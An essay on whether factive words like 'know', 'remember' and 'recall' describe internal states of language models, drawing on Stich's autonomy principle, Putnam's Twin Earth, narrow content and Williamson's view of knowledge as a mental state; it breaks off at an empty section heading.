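# Whether "knowing" and "remembering" describe what is inside a language model

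## Factive words and the parts of a language model

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers describe them with words made for human minds, such as when they say a model "knows" that Budapest is the capital of Hungary or "recalls" which sport Michael Jordan played. Philosophers and linguists call "know" a factive verb, meaning that it applies only if what is known is true. Whether Budapest is the capital of Hungary depends on Hungary, and inspecting a computer cannot settle it. A sentence about what a model knows therefore seems to concern the world as well as the model, and it is unclear how much of the sentence, if any, describes what goes on inside the model. Philosophers have long debated the same question about people, and most of the tools for addressing it in models come from that debate.

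### Factive verbs

"She believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be true even though the capital is Canberra, because the sentence describes only her opinion. "She knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false however sure she feels, because a person can know only what is true.

Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, lists "knows", "is aware", "realizes", "sees", "recognizes" and "notices" as factive expressions, and "thinks", "believes", "expects", "assumes" and "is sure" as non-factive ones. "Is sure" is non-factive because even a strong conviction can be false. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, adds perceiving, remembering and regretting that something is so to the factive states. In everyday English, "recall that" seems to be factive too, like "remember that". People may think they recall that Sydney is the capital of Australia,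 but they don't, because it is false.

Philosophers call a verb factive if sentences like "Carla knows that the ball was moved" entail that the ball was moved. Linguists also require the implication to survive when the sentence becomes a denial, a question or a supposition. A listener who hears "Carla doesn't know that the ball was moved" or "Does Carla know that the ball was moved?" will still think that the ball was moved. A speaker can explicitly cancel this implication ("she doesn't know it, because nobody moved the ball"), but Nagel observes that "know" then feels like the wrong word. With "thinks" in place of "knows", there is no such implication. Likewise, a researcher who writes that a model does *not* know some fact vouches for the fact as much as one who writes that it does.

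Factive verbs can also be followed by an embedded question. We can say "Carla knows where the ball is" but not "Carla believes where the ball is." The first sentence is true only if Carla has the right answer. Much writing about language models uses this form ("the model knows who wrote the book"), and it is easy to miss that the model's answer must be true because the sentence doesn't state the answer.

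Allan Hazlett argued that "know" is not factive at all, because people sometimes say that someone "knew" something that turned out to be false. For example, spectators may say they "know" that the home side will lose when it is far behind, and if it comes back to win, some people will still say that the crowd "knew" it would lose. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat such talk as exaggeration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last revised January 2026).

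### Being right and being unable to be wrong

A true belief could have been false, but knowledge could not, because a false state does not count as knowledge. Nagel illustrates the difference with an example from developmental psychology. A woman sees a ball go into a basket and leaves the room, and somebody moves the ball while she is away. She still believes it is in the basket, and will reach for it there when she returns, just as she would have before, but her belief is now false. She no longer knows where the ball is, though she felt no change when she lost that knowledge.

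Suppose somebody puts the ball back before she returns. Her belief is true again, but she has not regained her knowledge, because the ball is where she last saw it only by luck. So knowledge requires more than true belief, and epistemologists have worked hard to say what else it requires.

Traditionally, a person is said to know a proposition if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. A proposition is whatever someone believes or asserts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The justification requirement is meant to rule out lucky guesses. If a man decides for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he did not know that it would.

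*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he believes it on good evidence, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and he counted Jones's. Epistemologists have since proposed many repairs to this account of knowledge, but none has won general acceptance.

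Colin Radford doubted that knowing something requires believing it. In his example, Albert takes a quiz on English history, convinced that he is guessing, and gets most of it right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that Albert knows the year, since he must once have learned it, even though he does not believe it. If Radford is right, a machine could know things without having any beliefs. Others reply that Albert does tacitly believe it, or that such an unsure answer does not express knowledge.

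The other dispute is about whether "know" also has a weaker sense. John Hawthorne asked how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A teacher would count the students who answer "Vienna" without asking for their reasons. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others call this use loose talk. Even the lightweight sense requires truth, so a student who answers "Salzburg" does not know the capital.

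### The parts of a language model

When someone types "The capital of Hungary is" into a language model, the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to the numbers in each list. The list at one token's position after a given layer is a hidden state, and researchers who study the inner workings of models call the sequence of hidden states at one position the residual stream.

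Most layers have two parts. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, for example from "Hungary" to "is". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the program converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Here " Budapest" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

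What each layer adds depends on the weights, billions of numbers that the developers' training procedure adjusted as the model predicted text from a very large collection, the training data. The weights don't change in ordinary use. Activations, which include the hidden states, are the numbers that the program computes from a particular input, and they last only for that run.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized account of how a language model's parts process "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries a signal for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a signal for the person Michael Jordan. Weights in the same MLP link that signal to others, such as one for "plays basketball", so the first signal activates the second. Attention then carries the result to the last position, where it raises the probability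 of "basketball". In the simplest case, the link is a single weight. Real models spread their signals over many units, but Beckmann argues that the weights still store associations.

Nothing that happened after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data, has affected its weights. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt in which a user tells OpenAI's GPT-4o that they believe Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The model only had to confirm that the user believed this, but it did not, and Suzgun and colleagues attribute the failure to "its outdated knowledge". The phrase is natural enough, but it is rather odd on a factive reading, because a claim that has become false is no longer knowledge. In Williamson's human example, a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has been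 shot no longer knows that Lincoln is President, and has no way of telling that he has stopped knowing it.

### What "internal state" could name

Here, an internal state is one fully determined by the model's weights and its activations in a given run, whatever the outside world is like. Different kinds of things fit this definition.

One candidate is an association in the weights, such as the link from Michael Jordan to basketball, which is there even when the model is processing a soup recipe or isn't running. Beckmann compares such links to dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep. Another candidate is the activations of a single run, which he compares to occurrent beliefs, the ones active in a person's current thinking. He offers the comparison as a suggestion for later work and does not claim to have shown that models have either kind of belief.

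People may also mean a disposition to answer, or a tendency to produce certain words when asked certain things. This is the easiest candidate to test because it requires no access to the weights, but the answers can vary with the wording of the question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and yet give Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A prompt can also contradict what the model absorbed in training. If it states that the capital of Poland is London, a model will sometimes repeat London and sometimes give the answer from training.

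A disposition to answer "Budapest" is internal in the sense just given, but a disposition to answer *correctly* is at most partly internal, because what counts as correct depends on facts about Hungary. It is easy to switch from one description to the other without noticing.

### How researchers use the words

Papers from 2026 use this vocabulary freely. Beckmann opens by describing work on "how large language models recall facts stored in their weights". According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models "show evidence of factual recall through memorization of the training data". Another paper is titled *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues write that a model "knows a fact if it can correctly answer questions about it" in a range of equivalent contexts.

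Calderon and colleagues are more careful than most because they define exactly what they mean by "knowing". For each fact, they ask the model four questions, two in each direction between the two things the fact connects, and collect eight answers to each question. By their definition, the model knows the fact if, for every question, more than half of the answers that a grader could mark as right or wrong are right. The definition is based on the model's behaviour and doesn't mention weights or activations. They also define "encoding", their word for a fact's presence in the model, by behaviour.

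Truth comes in through the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues drew theirs from Wikipedia, kept only those unlikely to change over time, and checked the questions against web searches. Fierro and colleagues trace an older, cruder test to work from 2019. It counts a model as knowing a fact if the model fills in one blank correctly, and its facts come from a database that the researchers trust. In both cases, people have settled what is true before the model produces a word. This is sensible experimental practice, but it hides the factive part of "know" because the list of truths is fixed and only the model can vary.

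"Recall" is used even more loosely. Fierro and colleagues complained that their field had used "knowledge" "somewhat haphazardly", and the same complaint would apply to "recall". Beckmann points out that "factual recall" suggests the mechanism always produces correct facts, whereas the associations a model forms in training can be wrong. This is one of his reasons for preferring the term "feature recall". A model that has learned a popular mistake would produce it by the same mechanism that produces "basketball". Anyone who calls that mechanism recall whether or not its output is true is no longer using the word in its factive sense.

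### Three questions about one sentence

"The model knows that Budapest is the capital of Hungary" raises several questions that people tend to run together. Is it true? That depends on Hungary, on what the model does, and on what knowing requires. Some would say that it cannot be true, because a model is the wrong kind of thing to know anything. Nagel cites the linguists Pranav Anand and Valentine Hacquard, who observe that a report can be *right* that something happened but that nobody says a report *knows* it. Whether a model is more like a report or more like its reader is a large part of the dispute. (Whether models themselves understand the verb "know", which Suzgun and colleagues tested with 13,000 questions, is a different question.)

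A true sentence about a model need not report something internal to it. "This model is larger than its predecessor" is true partly because of the predecessor. Suppose "The model knows that Budapest is the capital of Hungary" is also true. If Hungary moved its capital to Debrecen tomorrow, that sentence would become false without any change to the model's weights. On what Williamson calls the standard view, which he rejects, this is because truth is a non-mental component of knowing. Stephen Stich turned the idea into a general test by asking what a subject shares with an exact physical replica.

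Even if the sentence is true, it may not explain anything the model does. On the day after the move, the same prompt would still yield "Budapest", through the same weights and activations, so the truth of that answer seems not to help explain why the model gives it. The same doubt arises about people. *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, an essay on how people read one another's minds, describes Mara, whose friend says Mara knows her key is in her purse. Hearing "knows" may make a listener less inclined to wonder whether Mara is right. But knowing where the key is does not guarantee that she will get her door open, and it is unclear what a psychologist gains by saying that she knows where it is rather than that she has a true belief about where it is.

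## The argument that knowing is partly outside the mind

A psychologist gains nothing by saying that Mara knows where her key is rather than that she believes it is in her purse, if an argument by the philosopher Stephen Stich is right. His article, *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (Stich, 1978), is mostly about belief, and whether a science of behaviour could keep the everyday idea that people act because of what they believe and want. He makes the point about knowledge early on, as a clarification, in only a few pages.

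### Stich's replica

Stich imagined a technology that could build an atom-for-atom living copy of a person. He claimed that the two would be psychologically identical, then raised an objection to his own claim. Suppose the original watched the Watergate hearings on television. A copy made years later has the same trace in its brain and would describe the hearings in the same words, but it can't remember seeing them, because it never saw them. So the two seem to differ in at least one psychological property, and Stich thought they could differ in the same way in what they know and what they see.

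He did not conclude that knowing and remembering aren't psychological, which he thought would be a high-handed piece of definition. He called them hybrids. Each seems to break down into a purely psychological part, such as believing something, and a part that isn't psychological, such as the truth of what one believes. What struck him as odd about hybrids is that nobody expects them to do any work in explaining behaviour. He therefore limited his claim to the properties that do such work. Written out in steps, the argument is:

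1. A person and an exact physical replica have the same current, internal physical properties.
2. A psychological theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person shares with every such replica. Stich called this the principle of psychological autonomy.
3. A person may know, see or remember that something is so while a replica does not, because their surroundings or their pasts differ.
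4. So a psychological theory that explains behaviour may not use knowing, seeing or remembering. It may use only what person and replica share, such as seeming to remember.

The argument works just as well if the replica matches the original by chance and lives centuries earlier or later.

In Stich's example, Jones writes on an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, but if the person who told him was only guessing, he believes it without knowing it. He writes the same answer in either case, and his belief explains why. Stich concluded that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant".

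This example is narrower than it looks. It is a theorem that there is no greatest prime, so Jones's belief could not have been false, and all that varies is whether his source was any good. Stich's other example brings in truth. He knew that Ouagadougou was the capital of Upper Volta, but this depended partly on how a city stood to a country, and no examination of Stich would reveal that. (Upper Volta took the name Burkina Faso in 1984, so his example has itself gone out of date.)

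### The same principle without replicas

Stich also stated the principle in terms of supervenience, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim had recently analysed. A family of properties S supervenes on a family W if any two things that share all their W properties must also share all their S properties. For instance, the picture on a screen supervenes on the colours and positions of the pixels, because two screens can't show different pictures if all their pixels match. The autonomy principle requires the properties in an explanatory psychology to supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties.

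Stich's principle excludes remembering because it counts only current properties, which leaves out the subject's history. It also excludes seeing that Jones is falling and knowing what the capital of Upper Volta is, because these depend on the subject's surroundings and the principle counts only internal properties. Someone could believe that everything mental depends on physical facts and still reject the principle, by including the subject's past and environment among those facts. Stich allowed that the past can explain how a person came to be in a certain psychological state, and denied only that it can be part of what makes it that state.

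One can deny that knowledge is a mental state by holding that two people in the same mental states could differ in what they know because they live in different worlds. As Martin Smith points out in *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental State*, this doesn't require thinking that anyone can split knowledge into a mental part and a non-mental part, although the word "hybrid" suggests such a split. This helps the hybrid view, because philosophers have long tried to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier and still haven't agreed on a list of parts that add up to it.

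### The mayor of Larkford

Nobody can make an exact replica of a person, but developers routinely run the same language model weights on many machines. The machines' atoms don't match, so the natural counterpart of Stich's replica is a computational copy, with the same weights and activations. That is looser than his atom-for-atom match, but I don't think the difference weakens the argument, because the atoms affect the model's answer only through the weights and activations.

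A program usually picks tokens partly at random, using a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Assume that the same weights, prompt and seed always produce the same run, including every activation.

Suppose Ana Ruiz was mayor of a town called Larkford when the model's training data ended. On Monday a user types "The mayor of Larkford is", and the model completes the sentence with "Ana Ruiz". She is still the mayor, so the answer is true. On Tuesday Ben Cole replaces her. On Wednesday someone types the same words, and the program uses the same random seed. Every layer adds the same numbers as on Monday, and the model again answers "Ana Ruiz", but the answer is now false.

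This applies Stich's argument about people and animals to a language model. The run on Wednesday is a replica of the run on Monday. If the model knew on Monday who the mayor was, it no longer knew on Wednesday, so its knowing on Monday cannot have consisted only of what happened in the run. Under the autonomy principle, a theory of why the model produced "Ana Ruiz" cannot use the concept of knowing.

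Stich imagined being frozen, shipped to Iceland and thawed out a century or two later in exactly the same state. He would still believe that it was the twentieth century and that there were many strawberry farms nearby, and he would be wrong about both. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is in a similar position whenever anyone uses it, though the gap is usually months rather than centuries.

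Therefore, nobody can tell from the run alone whether an answer is true. A test that looks only at the weights and activations must give the same result on Monday and on Wednesday, so it must be wrong on one of those days. Such a test could still be right most of the time, because most facts don't change from one day to the next and a model may process its good answers differently from its bad ones. The example of Larkford's mayor can't show whether models do this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

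"The model knows who the mayor is" could still have been true on Monday, and useful to say. Someone writing to the mayor needs the right name and doesn't need to know about the model's activations.

A longer explanation of the answer includes the fact that Ruiz was mayor. People wrote that she held the office because she did, and training on their texts adjusted the weights so that the model names her. Stich's principle allows this, just as it allows the past causes of a person's beliefs. But the longer explanation requires only that she was mayor when people wrote those texts. Whether the answer is true depends on whether she is still mayor when a user asks, which is not part of the explanation.

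### Twin Earth

In the exam example, Stich treated Jones's belief as the internal part of his knowledge and everything else as external. He could not maintain this division for most beliefs because of a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam.

Putnam described a distant planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that it has no H2O. Its lakes and rain are a different compound, XYZ, which is clear and odourless, quenches thirst, and boils and freezes at the same temperatures as water. The inhabitants speak as we do and call it "water". Smith, who retells the story, suggests setting it before 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A man on Earth who says "There's water in my flask" has a belief that is true only if the flask contains H2O. His double on Twin Earth says the same words, but he has never come across H2O, and his belief is true only if his flask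 contains XYZ. The two men are alike inside (if we ignore the water in human bodies), but they believe different things.

Tyler Burge made a similar argument about how other people use words. A woman who doesn't realise that arthritis affects only the joints tells her doctor that she has arthritis in her thigh, and she is mistaken. Another woman has the same history and the same internal states, but the people around her use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including hers. When she says the same thing, she is right. Burge concluded that what a person believes depends partly on things outside that person, a view called externalism about content. He thought this applied widely, because most of us defer to other speakers about the meanings of many words.

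Stich combined cases like Putnam's with a premise about when two people have the same belief. If you and Stich both believe that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta, each of you has a separate belief token, but the two tokens are of the same type. His premise was that if one token is true and another is false, they are not of the same type. Together with the autonomy principle, this premise excludes many beliefs from psychological explanation.

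Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and he will say so if asked. A replica of him made this morning will say the same, but its belief is false because it has never tasted any wine. By the premise, the two have different beliefs. But because they are replicas, the autonomy principle implies that they have the same explanatory properties, so believing that one has tasted the wine can't be one of those properties. The same argument applies to an ancestor of Stich's who hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water and believes it. The ancestor is wrong, but his double on Twin Earth is right, because some lizards there dissolve in XYZ. In this way Stich excluded most beliefs about oneself, one's place and time, other people and natural substances from the explanatory properties.

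He concluded only that anyone who accepts the autonomy principle must give up the hope that everyday explanations ("she ran to the phone because she believed she had won the lottery") will turn out to be instances of psychological laws about belief. He did not conclude that beliefs never cause actions, or that there are no such laws.

The obvious defence is to treat ordinary beliefs as hybrids too, each with an internal belief at its core. Stich agreed that something internal must be at the core but doubted that it was a belief. Whatever he and his double share doesn't determine which liquid or person they are thinking about, so it seems to be neither true nor false, and such a state is hardly a belief.

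This also affects the mayor example. If the model has beliefs, its belief on Monday was true and its belief on Wednesday was false, so by Stich's premise they were different beliefs. But the example was supposed to keep the belief the same while the knowledge was lost. We can repair it by putting Wednesday's date in the prompt and comparing two ways history could have gone, one in which Cole takes office on Tuesday and one in which he never does. The model then produces the same claim about the same day in both histories, and only the claim's truth varies. Stich's premise allows the belief to be the same in both, since he explained in an appendix that the premise compares beliefs within one possible world.

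Stich also conceded in the appendix that intuition could not support his premise. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it seems as natural to say that they have the same belief as to say that they have different ones. Stich relied instead on a family of theories in which believing is a relation between a person and an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. Someone who sorts beliefs differently can accept the autonomy principle and rule out fewer of them.

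### What a model's words are about

If a company on Twin Earth trained a model on texts that match ours letter for letter and ended up with the same weights, the model's answer to a question about water would arguably be about XYZ. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a general case for this view in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They argue that what an AI system's states are about depends on its relations to people, their practices and the environment, so probing inside the system alone can't reveal it. If they are right, we have to look outside a model even to identify which claim it has produced, before we ask whether the claim is true.

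Others doubt that a model's words are about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disputes Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument from externalism that a model could refer to things without knowing anything about their nature, as people often do. Someone who has picked up the name "Peano" from an unreliable mathematics website, along with a false story about what he proved, may still be talking about Peano. The paper replies that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, a condition it traces to Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism. Whether a model can have such an intention is as hard a question as whether it can have beliefs, so externalism by itself doesn't show that models refer to anything.

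### Narrow content

Jerry Fodor accepted the autonomy principle and agreed that everyday belief violates it. He proposed that psychology use another kind of content, narrow content, which doubles must share. The narrow content of a thought is a function from a thinker's surroundings to what the thought is about in those surroundings. For the thought "there's water in my flask", the function gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. In the original mayor example, the function would map the day of the run to the claim that Ruiz is mayor on that day. The Monday and Wednesday runs share this function, but it gives a different claim for each. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes narrow content as one way to describe an AI system's states without having to study its environment.

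Stich took up Fodor's proposal in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), an essay he wrote a little over a decade after the original article. Critics had complained that nobody can say what the narrow content of a thought is. We can't say that the doubles both think that water is wet, because one of them has never had a thought about water. Stich didn't find this very worrying. He suggested that for any ordinary belief, we can define a "bracketed" one that belongs to everyone who has the ordinary belief and to all their doubles.

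Stich's own objection was that narrow content groups together states that psychologists need to distinguish. If a trusted friend told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would Stich. On his account, their beliefs would have the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds would lead Stich to this belief and have no effect on Keller, so a psychologist who wants to predict what people will come to believe has to treat the two states differently. Stich preferred to sort states by their causes and effects, including the stimuli that produce them and the behaviour they produce. He called this "fat syntax". Kenneth Taylor replied that if narrow content is a function, Keller's function and Stich's might differ, because there might be surroundings in which their thoughts were about different things. Stich thought the idea of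 such a function was rather obscure.

The outcome of this argument matters little to the hybrid view of knowing. The two runs about the mayor have the same narrow content and the same fat syntax, and neither property includes the truth of the answer. The outcome does change the name for the internal part, and "belief plus truth" is at best shorthand.

### A finding or a choice of method?

Stich described the autonomy principle as having "a sort of regulative role in modern psychology", meaning that it guides psychologists in choosing their concepts. He did not claim to have discovered that it is true. Following Kim, he said that its support came partly from the success of theories that kept to it and partly from metaphysical convictions. He also reported that every psychologist he had met found it obvious. Some of them also favoured explanations in terms of belief and desire, and vigorously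 resisted the suggestion that such explanations conflict with the principle.

Stich later said that his argument attracted a fair amount of attention, "very little of it favorable". Some philosophers, including Burge, denied that psychology is limited to what doubles share. Others questioned whether everyday psychology treats doubles as having different beliefs.

In a 1983 book, Stich argued that everyday notions of what people believe have no place in a science of behaviour, but thirteen years later he wrote that the question was still open. In *Replies to Critics*, he explains that he had "rather naïvely" expected all serious psychology to turn into computational theories, and it hadn't. Research on biased reasoning and on how children come to understand other minds was flourishing, and it referred constantly to beliefs and desires. He allowed that these sciences may turn out to use those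 words in a special sense. He had also come to distrust the use of philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases, since experiments suggested that other people often don't share them.

These doubts are about his 1983 argument against using everyday beliefs in science, but they also bear on the autonomy principle. If a successful science uses everyday beliefs, and doubles can differ in those beliefs, then the science has succeeded while violating the principle. And Twin Earth, which shows that doubles can differ, is the kind of imaginary case he had stopped trusting.

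Two systems that are identical inside will behave alike if they get the same input. For people this is a plausible guess that nobody can test, but for a language model with a fixed seed, it is how an ideal program works. It doesn't follow that an explanation of behaviour may mention only what such duplicates share. A sunburn and an identical burn from a lamp need the same ointment, so a doctor can ignore the difference, but an official deciding whether to put up a warning on the beach can't. Likewise, an engineer tracing how the model arrived at "Ana Ruiz" needs to examine only that run, but a developer who wants to know why users keep getting the wrong mayor has to find out who the mayor is.

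*Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1990) states the conclusion of the autonomy argument in a way that fits this reading. In its version, explanations in terms of what people believe, so far as anyone can give them, fall outside the domain of cognitive science but could still be true. Researchers who study models also disagree about whether to start from a model's internals or its behaviour. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to find beliefs or desires by mapping a model's internal representations onto them are too fragile, and they want such research to start from behaviour. Even if the autonomy principle were established, it would not settle this dispute, because duplicates share their behaviour on a given input as well as their internal states.

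So someone who denies that knowing explains anything needs more than the autonomy principle. A more modest argument allows that what people believe depends on their surroundings. Smith calls a change in someone's mental states "switching" if it doesn't come about through any change inside them. Externalism about content permits switching. If we secretly moved a man to Twin Earth, his beliefs about "water" would come to be about XYZ, but only after he had been drinking and bathing in it for a good while. If knowing were a mental state, switching would be instant and would happen at any distance. Everyone who knew that Ruiz was mayor would change their state of mind when she left office, including people on other continents who hadn't heard.

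Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, explains why this is a problem and not just strange. Most philosophers think that the type of mental state a person is in affects what the person does. Believing that it's sunny leads to different behaviour from wishing that it were. But if a state can begin or end because of an event that had no effect on the person, it is hard to see what difference the state was making before. This seems to me a better reason than the autonomy principle for leaving knowing out of an explanation of the model's answer on Monday, because it doesn't require us to leave out ordinary beliefs too. Neither Smith nor Bricker regards it as decisive. Williamson, who holds that knowing is itself a state of mind, thinks that anyone who accepts externalism about content has no good reason to reject it about knowing.

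## The view that knowing is itself a mental state

Stich thought that knowing has a psychological part, such as believing, and a part that isn't psychological. Williamson thinks that knowing is entirely psychological. He counts it as a state of mind in the same sense as believing, hoping or being in pain, even though people can know only what is true.

Most philosophers agree that knowing involves a mental state, because someone who knows that it is raining also believes it. Williamson holds the stronger thesis that, for any proposition p, there is a mental state that a person is in if and only if she knows p. Like belief on most accounts, this state is necessary for knowing p, but it is also sufficient, so no further condition about the world has to be met.

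Williamson treats the view that knowing is a mental state as the natural starting point. People learn what "mental" means from examples, and knowing closely resembles the standard ones. He argues that it would be strange if fearing were a mental state but regretting were not, or if imagining were one but remembering were not. Philosophers might still find a good theoretical reason to exclude knowing, so he devotes much of his case to rejecting the reasons they have offered. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls how a 1994 audience reacted to an early version. One philosopher exclaimed, "If I thought you were right, I would give up philosophy!" A professor of English thought it obvious that knowing was a mental state and wondered why anyone would give a paper on so easy a question.

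### Why true belief is not a mental state

Williamson counts knowing as a mental state, but not true belief. When Rome is burning, some people believe that it is raining, and nobody thinks that they share a special state of mind that ends when the fire goes out. He thinks the same is true of people who believe that it is raining when it really is raining. They have an ordinary belief that happens to match the weather.

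On this view, having a true belief is a non-mental condition that lies between two mental ones, knowing and believing. Everyone who knows that it is raining has a true belief that it is raining, and everyone who has that true belief believes that it is raining. Williamson compares this to geometry. Every equilateral triangle is a triangle whose sides look equally long to the naked eye, and every such triangle is a triangle. Being equilateral and being a triangle are geometrical properties, but having sides that look equally long is not, because it depends on human eyesight.

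The same reasoning applies to definitions of knowledge. Williamson holds that a concept made by joining others with "and" is purely mental only if each of them is. "True" is not a mental concept, so "justified true belief" is not a purely mental one, and neither is any longer definition that lists truth as a separate condition. If "knows" is purely mental, no such definition can be right. Williamson says this is why every repair since Gettier has met a counterexample. The failures fit his view, but they also fit the view that knowledge is partly outside the mind and cannot be defined.

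Williamson argues that knowing can require truth without having truth as an ingredient. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but we can't get being red by adding some independent property to being coloured. The only candidates, such as "red if coloured", already use the idea of red.

### The most general factive state

Williamson calls knowing the most general factive mental state, meaning that a person knows something if she is in any factive mental state towards it. Seeing that the bus has left and remembering that it has left are both factive, and he regards each as a way of knowing that it has left. Being coloured is general in the same way, since a thing is coloured if it is red, green or any other colour.

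He makes this more exact by describing the verbs that stand for such states, which he calls factive mental state operators. A verb of this kind meets four conditions:

- It is factive.
- The verb names a state and not a process. We can say "she is proving that there are infinitely many primes", but not "she is knowing" it.
- It ascribes an attitude to a proposition, which the subject must grasp.
- Its meaning is not built up from the meanings of simpler parts.

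He then claims that "know" is one of these verbs, and that "know" applies whenever any of them does. Together these claims determine what "know" applies to. If some other verb, "schnow", also satisfied both, knowing and schnowing would entail each other, so the two verbs would apply in exactly the same cases.

Without the fourth condition, "believes truly" would count as a factive mental state operator, and every lucky guess that somebody believed would be knowledge. A critic may well think that a rule about the structure of words is a weak basis for deciding what is in the mind.

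Some philosophers have looked for factive states that aren't cases of knowing. Suppose a woman remembers yesterday's rain but stops believing it rained, because misleading evidence convinces her that she only imagined it. She seems to remember that it rained without knowing it. Williamson denies that she remembers *that* it rained. On his view, she remembers a situation in which it was raining. Similarly, somebody who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess but can't see that she is playing it. Regret is another disputed case, and Nagel sets the emotional verbs aside because the evidence about them is hard to interpret. Zaar (2021), in *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State*, examined recent objections of this kind, and others that appeal to knowing without believing, and found none convincing.

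On this view, belief should be explained in terms of knowledge. Williamson suggests that to believe p is, roughly, to treat p as if one knew it, for instance by relying on it when deciding what to do. He calls mere believing "a kind of botched knowing". In the later essay, he thinks believing depends on knowing in the same way that wanting and trying can't be understood without cases in which people do what they set out to do.

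### Self-knowledge, surroundings and causes

The citizen who hasn't heard about Lincoln shows that knowing could not be a mental state if people could always tell which mental states they were in. Williamson replies that they often can't. A man who thinks he doesn't care who wins a match may discover from his disappointment that he had been hoping for one side. Another, who has joined a sect, may think he believes the world will end next year, but his refusal to cash in his pension suggests otherwise. People usually have some special access to their own hopes and beliefs, and Williamson says they usually have the same access to what they know.

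Knowing also depends on a person's surroundings, so anyone who thinks the mind depends only on what is inside the head will object to calling it a mental state. Williamson replies that if arguments like Putnam's work, many beliefs depend on the surroundings too, because their content (what the person believes) does. He sees no principled reason why the attitude to that content, such as believing or knowing, shouldn't also depend on the surroundings.

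Another objection is that a fact outside the body can't help cause what the body does. Williamson answers that we seldom want to explain a bodily movement described in isolation. For example, we ask why Napoleon invaded Russia, and we answer that he believed Russia was militarily vulnerable. Both the question and the answer refer to Russia, which is outside Napoleon's body. This shows that explanations of behaviour can mention states that depend on the world, but not that any explanation needs knowledge rather than belief. To show that, Williamson needs an example in which belief explains the behaviour less well.

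### Can knowing be split into an inner and an outer part?

Williamson also argues that knowing is not a combination of an internal condition and an external one, even if we leave both unspecified. He argues this by recombining cases. Here is an invented example.

Priya asks two locals, Omar and Lena, whether a bridge is closed. Both say that it is, and they are right. In the first case, Omar has seen the barrier and Lena is making it up, and Priya trusts Omar and ignores Lena. In the second case, Omar and Lena swap roles, and Priya trusts Lena and ignores Omar. In both cases, she knows that the bridge is closed. A third case combines Priya's internal state from the first case with her surroundings from the second. She trusts Omar, but he is making it up, so her belief is true by luck and she doesn't know that the bridge is closed.

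Williamson calls knowing "prime", meaning that it can't be split into an internal condition plus an external one. If it could, Priya would know in the mixed case, but she doesn't. She would meet the internal condition because she is the same inside as in the Omar case, where she knows, and the external condition because her surroundings are the same as in the Lena case, where she also knows.

The philosopher Ruben objects that the argument switches between more and less general descriptions of the conditions, and that it is unsound with either kind. The argument fails if the condition is "knowing by trusting Omar", because that isn't true of Priya in the Lena case. It is harder to see what goes wrong if the condition is simply knowing that the bridge is closed.

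But even a sound argument of this form would not show that knowing is mental. Carrying the key to one's own front door is prime in the same sense, and it isn't a mental state. A woman and her neighbour may each carry the right key, but the woman's key won't fit the neighbour's door. The argument only requires that two things have to match. Williamson uses it to argue that believing is prime as well, given what Twin Earth shows about content. If so, his opponents can't say that belief is a simpler, more internal state and therefore better suited to psychology. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) treats knowing and remembering as composite but still gives them distinctive roles in causing behaviour. So whether knowing can be split into parts and whether it explains anything may be separate questions.

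Adam Leite rejected this argument and two others, one based on the failure to define knowledge and the other on the difficulty of saying what its internal element could be. He thought that the last of these, if properly developed, leads to a good argument that knowledge is not purely mental. Williamson can reply that his opponents still have to give a reason for excluding knowing from the mental, so each side in effect expects the other to prove its case.

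### The burglar who searches all night

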